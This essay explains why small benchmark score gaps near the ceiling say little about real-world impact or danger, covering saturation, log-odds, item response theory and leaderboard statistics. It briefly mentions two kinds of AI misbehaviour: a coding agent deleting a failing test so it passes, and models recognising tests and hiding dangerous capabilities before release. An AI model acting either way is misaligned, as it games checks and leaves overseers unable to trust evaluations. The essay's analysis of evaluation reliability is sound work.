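# Do small differences between AI models near the top of a benchmark predict real-world impact and danger?

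## The question, and the terms needed to ask it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model. Companies look at the scores when choosing which model to pay for, and governments look at them when trying to judge whether a model could help someone do serious harm. On many older benchmarks, the leading models now get nearly everything right, and their scores often differ by only a point or two. A gap that small may be due to chance or may reflect a large difference in what the models can do.

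Suppose model A scores 97% on a benchmark and model B scores 98%. A buyer at an insurance company wants to know whether B will make fewer mistakes in reading claims, and whether the saving would cover a higher price. She can infer from the scores that both models do well on tasks like the benchmark's, but that tells her little if insurance claims don't resemble those tasks. A researcher who trained B with a new method wants to know whether the method works. To infer that, he also needs to know how many tasks the benchmark contains and how much the same model's score varies between runs. A safety official wants to know whether B can do something dangerous that A cannot. The one-point gap hardly helps her, but she can infer that both models have nearly all of whatever ability the benchmark measures, so if that ability is dangerous, she should worry about A as well.

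### The basic terms

An item is a single question or task in a benchmark. SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, has 731 public items. In each, the model must add a feature to existing software. It passes if its code satisfies hidden tests without breaking what worked before. The score is the share of items passed.

The ceiling is the highest score that a benchmark allows in practice. If two answer keys in a hundred are wrong, a model that knows every right answer scores 98%. Real ceilings can be much harder to locate. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark the company had earlier recommended to other developers. AI agents supervised by researchers marked 200 of the 731 items as broken, and experienced software engineers, with five reviewing each item, marked 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the items were broken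 and withdrew its recommendation. Some of the broken items have tests that require details the instructions never mention, so correct work fails. Others have tests so loose that unfinished work passes. The best score had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the items are sound, at least ten of those 80 points came from broken items.

A benchmark is saturated when the top models score near the ceiling and can't be told apart statistically. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found saturation in nearly half of the sixty benchmarks it studied. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* describes GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as "clearly saturated". Saturation can be good news, since on a sound benchmark it means that the models have mastered the task.

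Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts a later, separately measured outcome. An entrance exam has predictive validity if students with higher marks later earn better degrees. A programming benchmark has it if higher-scoring models also write more code that working programmers accept.

Two further terms concern harm, although the first, uplift, applies equally to useful work. Uplift is how much better people do with a model than without it. In November 2026 Anthropic described an exercise in which teams used its model Claude Mythos 5.2 on a research problem involving either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the result from the system card, the document of test results that accompanies a release. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model,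 compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. Measuring uplift directly would require a second group working without the model.

Propensity is how often a model does a harmful or dishonest thing that it is able to do. Two programming agents may both be able to make a failing test pass by deleting the test. If one does this in 1 job out of 1,000 and the other in 1 out of 20, their propensities differ fiftyfold, but their benchmark scores may be identical.

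### Why percentage points mislead near the top

A percentage point is always the same number of items, but it is a larger share of the remaining failures when the score is higher. Going from 50% to 51% removes one failure in fifty, while going from 98% to 99% removes half of them. Between A and B, failures fall by a third, from three in a hundred to two.

The usual way to account for this is to convert scores to log-odds by dividing the chance of success by the chance of failure, then taking the logarithm (here the natural one).

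| Score | Failures per 100 items | Odds of success | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 51% | 49 | 1.04 | 0.04 |
| 97% | 3 | 32.3 | 3.48 |
| 98% | 2 | 49.0 | 3.89 |
| 99% | 1 | 99.0 | 4.60 |

In log-odds, the step from 98% to 99% is more than seventeen times as large as the step from 50% to 51%, and about as large as a rise from 50% to 67%. The step from A to B is as large as a rise from 50% to about 60%, which few people would call small.

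How much the buyer gains from B still depends on how her company finds errors. Suppose it processes 10,000 claims a month and they resemble the benchmark's items. Then A makes 300 errors and B makes 200. If each error surfaces by itself and takes an hour to fix, B saves 100 hours a month. If errors stay hidden until somebody checks, staff must read all 10,000 claims with either model, and B saves much less.

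The arithmetic also assumes that the remaining failures are the model's mistakes, not errors in the answer key. If 2% of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong, a model that rises from 97% to 98% may have eliminated all its real mistakes. A model that scores 99% has matched at least one wrong answer, perhaps by luck or because the answers were in its training data, so the gain from 98% to 99% is a reason for suspicion.

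### How the inference from score to consequence can fail

Inferring a difference in real-world impact or danger from a difference in benchmark scores takes three separate inferences, and each can fail while the others hold. The score difference may be noise. It may be real but of unknown size, because a point does not represent the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale. Or it may be real and large, but in an ability that has little to do with impact or danger.

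Noise is the easiest of these to estimate. On a benchmark of 200 items, A answers 194 correctly and B answers 196. If the items are a random sample from a larger pool of similar ones, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 percentage points, so two equally good models could easily differ by one point by chance. By the same rough calculation, the benchmark would need around 1,900 items for a one-point gap to be statistically significant at the conventional 95% level. Comparing the models item by item can give a more precise estimate, because both answered the same questions.

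Besides chance, testers' decisions about how to score refusals can change a model's score. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, declined some science questions under its safety rules, so testers had to either pass those questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, or mark them as failures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis used the older model's answers for roughly 8% of the tasks in its index and counted them in the score. The choice of how to score that many tasks can easily change the result by more than a one-point lead.

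The size of a difference between percentage scores is hard to interpret because the scores may not form an interval scale, on which one unit is the same amount everywhere. Celsius is an interval scale, so going from 10 to 11 degrees is the same increase in temperature as going from 30 to 31. The essay *General capability* argues that benchmark data may be only ordinal, which means they rank models but don't show how far apart they are. If so, nobody can use them to measure how fast AI is progressing or how much capability extra computing power adds.

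For example, Claude Fable 5 led its nearest rival by 0.2 points on GPQA Diamond, a version of the science test (94.5% to 94.3%). It led the same rival by 12.4 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test across many subjects, when neither model used tools (56.8% to 44.4%). These figures come from Anthropic's launch table, reprinted in CodingFleet's *Claude Fable 5 complete review*. The gaps still differ when converted to log-odds, at about 0.04 on GPQA Diamond and 0.50 on Humanity's Last Exam. GPQA Diamond's ceiling may be compressing the gap, or Fable 5's advantage may be on the kind of question that only the harder exam contains. The scores aren't enough to determine which explanation is right, so the size of the difference between the models remains unclear.

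A benchmark may also fail to measure what matters. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an independent evaluator, examined code that AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 had written for SWE-bench Verified, a predecessor of SWE-Bench Pro. All of the code had passed the benchmark's automatic tests, but the people who maintain the software would have rejected roughly half of it, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of acceptable work, because a human programmer would have received comments and revised the code. Still, a score of 60% is not an estimate of the share of real problems a model solves. The ranking of models stays the same if each loses half its passes, but it may change if maintainers reject some models' passing code more often than others'.

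Developers can widen that gap by training for the benchmark itself. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) uses "benchmaxxing" for the extreme case, in which a model scores high but lags in the abilities the scores should reflect. It also notes that most benchmarks consist of narrow tasks, such as fixing a bug or writing a report, while AI's economic effect depends on whether it can take over messier, open-ended jobs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), guided by more than a hundred experts, uses "evaluation gap" for the general problem that pre-release test results do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. Six months later, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still listed consistent gaps between what benchmarks suggest AI agents can do and the real tasks they do reliably.

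A small difference in capability may still have large effects. Epoch AI notes that where the best product takes most of the market, even a slight lead in capability could bring its developer most of the revenue. The size of a difference and the size of its effects therefore need separate evidence.

### Ranking models and ruling out danger

People use benchmark scores for two purposes that require different evidence. The buyer and the researcher use them to rank models. The official hopes to use them to show that a model is too weak to be dangerous, as developers have done in some of their safety decisions.

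A test with many faults can still rank models correctly. If models A and B take it under the same conditions, a fault that lowers both scores by the same amount doesn't change their order. The same fault can be serious when the aim is to rule out danger, because that requires an upper limit on what a model can do. The overly strict tests in SWE-Bench Pro, for example, reject correct work and so make every model look weaker than it is. This may not matter to someone choosing between two models, but someone arguing that neither can write a certain kind of software will have underestimated both. Loose tests, which accept unfinished work, err on the safer side for ruling out danger because they make models look stronger than they are.

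An upper limit also needs a threshold, a level of performance below which the ability would be harmless. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's higher threshold for biological risk, but complained that nobody had said what number would have crossed it. The one-point gap between A and B matters to the official only if a threshold lies between their scores.

A low score is also not reassuring unless the model showed its full ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A model might also improve after the test. Epoch AI observes that if a model learns from repeated attempts at a task, testing before release can't establish an upper limit on what it can do. Epoch AI checks for such learning by having models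 play a long strategy board game repeatedly, and by August 2026 it had found little or none.

Saturation does more damage to a benchmark's use for reassurance than to its use for ranking. When A and B both reach the ceiling, a harder benchmark can restore the ranking. It restores the reassurance only if the models fail it and if failing it implies that they are harmless, which is a much more demanding requirement than ranking them.

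Even a perfect measure of ability would not capture all of a model's danger, which also depends on its safeguards and on who can use it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. The two products therefore offer different opportunities for misuse, even though their underlying ability is the same.

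### Where things stand in late 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 came out on November 9, 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks it first of 74 models on the company's Intelligence Index, with a score of 65 against a median of 40 for comparable models. It was also the most expensive of the 73 models ranked on cost, at $26.54 per index task, and took about 44 minutes per task. A buyer might reasonably choose the second-ranked model to save money or time. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says the index combines nine evaluations and cautions that it may not apply directly to every use.

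The leading model's score of 65 leaves room for improvement partly because the index's maintainers have changed its tests. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reported that version 4.0 dropped three benchmarks that developers had long cited in their marketing. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced more tests with harder ones that "better separate frontier models". The gap between two top models therefore depends partly on which tests the maintainers chose, and they chose some tests because those tests spread the models out.

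The leaders are also close together on other measures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. In March 2026, Anthropic was rated 1,503, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. The ratings work like chess ratings, so Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means that voters would prefer its answer about 53% of the time. The same report records a gain of 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, so models can be close together while all of them improve quickly.

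In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, one researcher suggests that benchmarks now explain less of what people want to know about a system's performance. Another answers that this is close to a "golden age of benchmarking", because there is much more to measure in capable models than there was in weak ones. Both could be right if the number of useful measurements is growing, but more slowly than the number of things people want to know.

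## Measurement theory: how well a test measures ability near its ceiling

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of formulas that relate a test-taker's ability to their chance of answering each item correctly. Psychologists and educational testers developed it for human exams. AI researchers now apply it to benchmarks by treating models as the test-takers, and some scales that combine benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, use a similar formula. Researchers can use IRT to calculate how much precision a test loses near its ceiling. But the calculation depends on assumptions, and near the ceiling these can affect the result more than the scores do.

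### From ability to the chance of a correct answer

The simplest version is the Rasch, or one-parameter logistic, formula. It gives each test-taker an ability, θ, and each item a difficulty, b. The chance P of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

so the log-odds of success are simply θ − b. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. One more unit of ability raises it to 73%. But a model that is already four units above the difficulty gains very little from a fifth, going from 98.2% to 99.3%. The curve is S-shaped, and models near the ceiling are on its flat upper end.

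The ability scale θ has no natural zero or unit. Researchers set both by convention, for example by setting the average ability in some group of models to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. They disagree about whether equal steps in θ represent equal differences in ability.

Under the Rasch formula, if two models answer the same items, their ability estimates depend only on how many they get right. The two-parameter formula drops this feature by giving each item a discrimination, a, as well:

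P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

A larger discrimination, *a*, makes the curve steeper around the item's difficulty. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports one item with a discrimination of about 2.45. A model whose ability is half a unit above that item's difficulty has a 77% chance of success. If the discrimination were 0.5, the chance would be 56%.

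*Position* (2025) points out that two models with equal accuracy can receive different ability estimates. Suppose a benchmark has 200 items of difficulty 0, half with a discrimination of 0.5 and half with a discrimination of 2. Two models each miss four items, so both score 98%. If one misses only weakly discriminating items, its estimated ability is about 6.4. If the other misses only sharply discriminating items, its estimate is about 3.4, because a very able model should almost never fail those. Errors in the discrimination values would therefore make the ability estimates less accurate.

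The three-parameter formula adds a floor, c, for guessing:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With four answer options, blind guessing succeeds a quarter of the time, which suggests a c of 0.25. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that the value is often lower in practice, which makes "pseudo-chance level" a better name for it than "guessing parameter". The four-parameter formula also adds an upper limit, d:

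P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

If d is 0.97, even the most able test-taker fails 3% of the time, which on a single item may be due to an occasional slip. Across a whole benchmark, d is the ceiling on the expected score.

All four formulas assume local independence, meaning that among test-takers of equal ability, success on one item does not predict success on another. AI models can violate this assumption even though they usually answer each question with no memory of the others, as *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* explains. If two questions depend on the same chemical fact, a model that knows the fact tends to get both right, and an equally able model that doesn't know it tends to miss both. A benchmark with many such overlaps measures ability less precisely than its number of items suggests.

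### How precision falls as scores rise

Fisher information measures how much the response to an item narrows down the test-taker's ability. For the two-parameter formula it is

I = a²P(1 − P)

The information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is approximately one divided by the square root of the total information. An item gives the most information when the model has a 50% chance of success. When the chance is 98%, the tester is almost certain of the result beforehand and learns little from seeing it.

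The table gives the results for a benchmark of 200 identical items with a discrimination of 1.

| Score | Information per item | Total information | Standard error of ability | Standard error of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 50.0 | 0.14 | 3.5 points |
| 90% | 0.090 | 18.0 | 0.24 | 2.1 points |
| 95% | 0.048 | 9.5 | 0.32 | 1.5 points |
| 98% | 0.020 | 3.9 | 0.51 | 1.0 point |
| 99% | 0.010 | 2.0 | 0.71 | 0.7 points |

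As a model's score rises toward the ceiling, the score becomes more precise but the estimate of the model's ability becomes less precise. The score barely responds to ability in this range, so a small error in the score corresponds to a large error in ability. A benchmark would need about 2,550 items to measure the ability of a model that scores 98% as precisely as 200 items measure the ability of one that scores 50%. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists poor separability among top models as one reason to doubt that benchmarks reflect what models can really do.

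Models A and B, which score 97% and 98% on this benchmark, differ by 0.42 units of ability, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.65. The gap is therefore about 0.64 standard errors wide, the same as it was in percentage points, so converting scores to abilities does not change the strength of the evidence.

### Why a perfect score has no finite ability estimate

Suppose a third model answers all 200 items correctly. The usual way to estimate its ability, θ, is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value of θ that makes the observed answers most probable. The probability of 200 correct answers is the product of the probabilities of answering each item correctly. Each of these rises with θ, so a higher θ always makes the result more probable, and the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite.

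A perfect score sets a lower limit on the model's ability but no upper limit, so it does not mean that the model is infinitely able. A model with a 98.5% chance of success on each item would get a perfect score only about one time in twenty, so this model's true chance is probably higher than 98.5%, but the test can't show how much higher. This is the worst case for the safety official, because she needs an upper limit.

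Researchers usually avoid infinite estimates by adding a prior, which states how plausible each ability is before the answers are seen. They multiply the probability of the answers by the prior and choose the θ that makes the product largest. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This prior makes extreme abilities improbable, which keeps the estimate finite.

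The ability estimated from a perfect score depends heavily on the prior. If the 200 items have difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, priors with standard deviations of 1, 2 and 3 give estimates of 3.9, 5.1 and 5.7, respectively. The corresponding chances of failing an item are 2.0%, 0.6% and 0.3%. The sixfold difference between the highest and lowest failure rates comes entirely from the prior, because the answers are the same in all three cases.

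The prior also affects models that score just below perfect. A prior with a standard deviation of 1 lowers A's estimate from 3.48 to 3.05 and B's from 3.89 to 3.28. B's estimate falls more because the test provides less information about B. The gap between them shrinks from 0.42 to 0.23, and someone who saw only the ability estimates would not know that the prior had removed almost half of it. The prior would matter less if the test had more items or harder ones.

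### How the assumed ceiling changes the size of a gap

The calculations so far assume that a perfect model would score 100%. If the ceiling is a lower score, d, the relevant distance is from a model's score, P, to d, and the log-odds become the logarithm of P / (d − P).

| Assumed ceiling | Log-odds at 95% | Log-odds at 96.5% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.94 | 3.32 | 0.37 |
| 99% | 3.17 | 3.65 | 0.49 |
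| 98% | 3.46 | 4.16 | 0.71 |
| 97% | 3.86 | 5.26 | 1.40 |

The gap is as large as a rise from 50% to 59% in the middle of the scale if the ceiling is 100%, but as large as a rise from 50% to 80% if the ceiling is 97%. On a 200-item benchmark, six faulty items are enough to lower the ceiling from 100% to 97%.

Lowering a benchmark's ceiling to account for faulty items makes the estimated gap between two models larger but also less certain, so it doesn't show that gaps on faulty benchmarks are usually large. On 200 items, lowering the ceiling from 100% to 97% makes the estimated gap almost four times as large, but raises its standard error from about 0.5 to about 2.7. If the ceiling were 96.5% or less, the better model would have reached it, and its estimated ability would be infinite.

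Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to estimate the ceiling from the answers themselves by fitting the four-parameter formula to eight safety benchmarks, which test whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and tell the truth. By a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters, the guessing floor improved the fit on one benchmark and the upper limit on none. On several benchmarks, the four-parameter formula fitted the answers less closely than the three-parameter formula. Because the three-parameter formula is a special case of the four-parameter one, this can only happen when the software fails to find the best solution. The researchers were fitting up to about 5,000 parameters to the answers of about 170 models.

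The alternative is to inspect the items. IRT can help find faulty ones, but people still have to decide which answers are right, and they may disagree. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the AI agents and the engineers differed by nearly seven percentage points on the share of items that were broken. An uncertainty that large about a ceiling would be more than twice the range the table covers.

The guessing floor matters much less for strong models. A floor of 25% reduces the information from each item by 40% at the middle of the item's curve, where ability equals difficulty, but by only about 1% at a score of 98%.

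### Harder items

The most direct remedy is to use items that strong models sometimes fail. If items discriminate equally well, one that B has a 50% chance of answering correctly gives as much information about B's ability as about 13 items that it has a 98% chance of answering correctly. Sixteen of these harder items would measure B's ability slightly more precisely than the 200-item benchmark does. Programmes for gifted children apply the same principle by using tests made for older students.

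The new items have to measure the same ability as the old ones. A question can be hard because it requires difficult reasoning or recall of an obscure fact, and a model may improve at one but not the other. The items' difficulties also need to be spread out. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) estimated item difficulties for 25 benchmarks and found that many have gaps, ranges of difficulty that contain no items. The paper proved that a benchmark may be unable to detect an improvement confined to a range no wider than its largest gap, however many times the tester repeats it.

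This is a worst case. Under the Rasch formula, which Sun and colleagues used to estimate the difficulties, greater ability raises the chance of success on every item, so a gap could not completely conceal progress. The problem arises when real models improve unevenly. To fill the gaps, the researchers rewrote existing items to reach the missing difficulty levels. Adding three items per benchmark reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%.

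### Adaptive testing and weighting by discrimination

Few benchmarks can consist only of items that suit the best model, because people also want to test weaker ones. Adaptive testing solves this by giving different models different items. The tester starts with a rough estimate of a model's ability and gives the item that provides the most information at that estimate. A correct answer raises the estimate and usually leads to a harder item, and a wrong answer does the opposite. The tester stops when the standard error is small enough or after a planned number of items. Because the models answer different items, the tester compares their estimated abilities rather than their percentages of correct answers.

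Adaptive testing also favours items that discriminate well, because information rises with the square of an item's discrimination, a. An item with a discrimination of 2 gives four times as much information as one with a discrimination of 1 and the same chance of success. Even without adaptive selection, the two-parameter formula weights answers by discrimination, so a correct answer raises the estimate more on a sharply discriminating item than on a weakly discriminating one. This weighting should reduce the influence of faulty items, since a mislabelled question often fails to separate strong models from weak ones.

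Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, tested both ideas. They fitted the two-parameter formula to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks, including MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. They then tested 61 to 94 checkpoints (copies saved at successive stages of training) of each of six other models. They compared three methods: accuracy on randomly chosen items, IRT ability on randomly chosen items, and Fluid Benchmarking, their name for IRT ability on adaptively chosen items.

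| Measure | Items used | Accuracy, random items | IRT ability, random items | IRT ability, adaptive items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicted rank (lower is better) | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation between checkpoints (lower is better) | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |
| Agreement between training order and results (higher is better) | 10 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
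| | 500 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Of the method's two parts, using IRT ability in place of accuracy did more to improve the predicted ranks, and adaptive selection did more to reduce fluctuations. The advantage in predicted rank was large with 10 items and small with 500. Adaptive selection also picked fewer mislabelled questions, averaging 0.01 in a set of 100 from MMLU, compared with 0.75 for random selection.

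The last measure in the table concerns saturation. Hofmann and colleagues reasoned that later checkpoints should be better, so an unsaturated benchmark should give them higher results. Over the final 30% of training, one seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 500 randomly chosen HellaSwag items fluctuated around the same level, while its estimated ability on 500 adaptively chosen items kept rising. Over the whole training run, the correlation between training order and result was 0.91 for accuracy and 0.99 for Fluid Benchmarking. An apparent plateau in accuracy can therefore hide continuing improvement, at least when the benchmark still contains hard enough items.

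Separating two finished models at the top of a leaderboard is harder than tracking one model's training. The models tested were also small by current standards, with 2.8 to 65 billion parameters. "Rank" meant rank on a second benchmark of the same ability, so the experiment does not show that the method predicts useful work better than accuracy does.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that the benefit of adaptive testing can disappear as a test gets longer. With about ten items, their adaptive tests estimated full scores on three safety benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than randomly chosen items did. With 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Adaptive testing therefore reduces the number of items a tester needs, but a tester who can run the whole benchmark may gain little precision from it.

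Adaptive testing also raises a security concern, because it keeps reusing the most informative items. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* explains that administrators of human tests limit how often each item appears, because an item that circulates among candidates no longer measures what it did. With AI models, the corresponding risk is that an item enters the training data.

### Calibrating items on a small family of models

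All these remedies require good estimates of difficulty and discrimination. Testers get them by calibration: they give the items to many test-takers and fit the formula to the results. Human exams often have thousands of test-takers, but Hofmann and colleagues had 102 models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had up to 192, and Sun and colleagues used 12 for most of their benchmarks.

In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) found in simulations that errors in item parameters shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of test-takers, so halving the error takes four times as many models. Asking the same model again reduces random variation in its answers but does not add a test-taker.

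Developers also often build new models by modifying an existing one, and the new models may share its strengths and mistakes. When Takayama and Shimizu compared estimated ability with average performance on MMLU's questions about government and politics, models derived from those of the French company Mistral formed a separate band. The standard calculation of error treats each model as independent, so it can overstate the precision of the calibration when models are related. The 6,544 leaderboard entries in Takayama and Shimizu's data therefore provide less information than 6,544 independent test-takers would.

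*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) examined these problems in 18,000 simulated conditions based on six benchmarks. Classical methods of fitting IRT sometimes needed too much computation to run on large benchmarks. Faster methods could handle the size but gave unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few models or when abilities did not follow a normal distribution. Real collections of models are often small and not normally distributed in ability, since they may contain one cluster of strong models and another of weak ones.

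Discrimination is particularly hard to estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that it varied roughly tenfold among the items of each benchmark, so the information from two items can differ a hundredfold even when the chance of success on both is the same. To test whether the estimates were stable, they split the models into two halves, picked the 25 most discriminating items using one half, and re-estimated their discrimination using the other. On two benchmarks, the second estimates were only 28% and 38% of the first, because the highest estimates tend to be ones that are too high by chance. When the researchers added priors to the item parameters, these percentages rose to 68% and 76%.

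The extreme cases resemble the perfect-score problem. If every model passes an item, its estimated difficulty goes to minus infinity. If an item separates all the stronger models from all the weaker ones, its estimated discrimination goes to infinity. Both cases are more common in small groups of models, and a saturated benchmark has many items that every model passes.

### Whether to estimate discrimination at all

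With so few models, a formula that ignores real differences between items may work better than one that estimates them badly, but the evidence is mixed. In the data of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, a statistical test rejected equal discrimination on all eight benchmarks. A criterion that penalises extra parameters more heavily still favoured the Rasch formula, which assumes equal discrimination, on seven of them. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) compared how well the formulas predicted answers that the researchers had held back. The Rasch formula predicted best in three of the four categories of behaviour, and the three-parameter formula predicted best in the fourth, refusal of harmful requests. Items almost certainly differ in discrimination, but there may be too few models to estimate the differences well.

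Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, found that testing models on only the most informative items can overstate their accuracy on the full benchmark. They fitted the one-, two- and three-parameter formulas to about 100 models' answers on translated versions of two benchmarks, then used each formula to select the most informative half of the items. On the MMLU questions, they compared accuracy on that half with accuracy on all the items, using models left out of the calibration. The items selected with the two-parameter formula overstated accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and those selected with the three-parameter formula by about 18.

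Rankings of the same held-out models also became less accurate as the formula gained parameters. The correlation between rank on the selected half and rank on the full set was 1.00 with the Rasch formula, 0.83 with two parameters and 0.69 with three, compared with about 0.70 for randomly chosen items. On the other benchmark, a set of mathematics problems, the correlation was above 0.95 with all three formulas.

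The 10- and 18-point biases are errors in raw accuracy on selected items. An ability estimate that accounts for item difficulty need not have the same bias, but it needs correct item parameters, and those depended on the fitting method. When Dhar and colleagues fitted the same answers with two methods, the discriminations were almost uncorrelated, at 0.13 for the two-parameter formula and −0.02 for the three-parameter one. They rejected one method because it had pushed discriminations towards zero or below. The other gave moderately stable results when they split the models in half, with a correlation of about 0.6. All their models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the figures may differ for leading models.

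### The model at the top

A new leading model is, by definition, more able than the models used for calibration. Hofmann and colleagues explain that if no calibration model solved an item, the fit gives it the same maximum difficulty as every other unsolved item, even though some may be just beyond those models and others far beyond them. An adaptive test of a stronger model soon reaches these items and cannot rank them by difficulty. The researchers therefore recommend refitting the item parameters regularly as new models appear.

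Even with perfect calibration, the Rasch and two-parameter formulas assume that a single number can describe each model, so the more able of two models should have the better chance on every item. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, found clear exceptions among 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two models with accuracies of 64.97% and 64.85% differed by seven correct answers in total, yet one was better at ordering adjectives and the other at a type of logical deduction.

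Some of the differences had little to do with reasoning. Two versions of a smaller model differed by 17 correct answers overall. On a task about humorous changes to names, one was about 30 percentage points better when the correct option was A, and the other was about 35 points better when it was C. Luo and colleagues estimated how much such tendencies contributed to each model's score. Removing that contribution moved two models that were only 14 correct answers apart hundreds of places in opposite directions in the ranking. These models were far from the ceiling, and many of the 1,348 models had similar scores, so a small change in score could change a model's rank a lot. The leading models on a saturated benchmark also have similar scores, so a preference for option A could decide their order too.

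## Statistical studies of leaderboards: which differences at the top are real

To count the benchmarks that no longer separate leading models, Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when those models are statistically tied near the ceiling, the sense used so far. Some other researchers use the term once models match human scores, and others once scores stop rising. If the scores are close together but well below the ceiling, Akhtar and colleagues call the benchmark stagnated. Stagnation can end when developers find a better way to build models, and they give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example.

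They drew most of their benchmarks from 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They dropped benchmarks that used images, had unclear scoring or lacked up-to-date results, and added some to fill gaps, which left 60. For each, they recorded the scores of the top five models.

### The saturation index

The index compares the gap between first and fifth place with the gap that chance might produce. If the first model scores s₁, the fifth scores s₅, and the benchmark counts as having m items, then

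R = (s₁ − s₅) / √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m)

S = exp(−R²)

R is the gap between the first and fifth models, measured in standard errors, and S is the saturation index. S is 1 when the two models tie, 0.37 when they are one standard error apart, and 0.02 when they are two apart. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high saturation, and 14 of those had very high saturation.

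Akhtar and colleagues don't estimate the ceiling separately in the formula. They use the best score so far, so the leading model is at the ceiling by definition. The 29 therefore include benchmarks that count as stagnated under the paper's own definition. LiveBench, whose maintainers regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99 although its best models score only about 79%.

### How many items count

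By default, Akhtar and colleagues set m to the square root of the number of items in the benchmark, so 100 items count as 10 and 10,000 count as 100. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. If m were the full number of items, the largest benchmarks would look unsaturated however close the models' scores were.

This choice has a large effect. Suppose the top model scores 98% and the fifth 97% on 1,000 items. If all 1,000 items are counted, the gap is about 1.4 standard errors, below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 95% level, and the index is 0.13 (low saturation). With the default, the 1,000 items count as 32, the gap is only a quarter of a standard error, and the index is 0.94 (very high saturation). This gap would need about 3.5 million items to be significant under the square-root rule, compared with about 1,900 in an ordinary test.

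Akhtar and colleagues give the details of five benchmarks, from which one can work out what the index would be if every item counted.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Index, default | Gap in standard errors, all items counted | Index, all items counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 2.9 | below 0.01 |
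| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | 4.2 | below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | 8.7 | below 0.01 |

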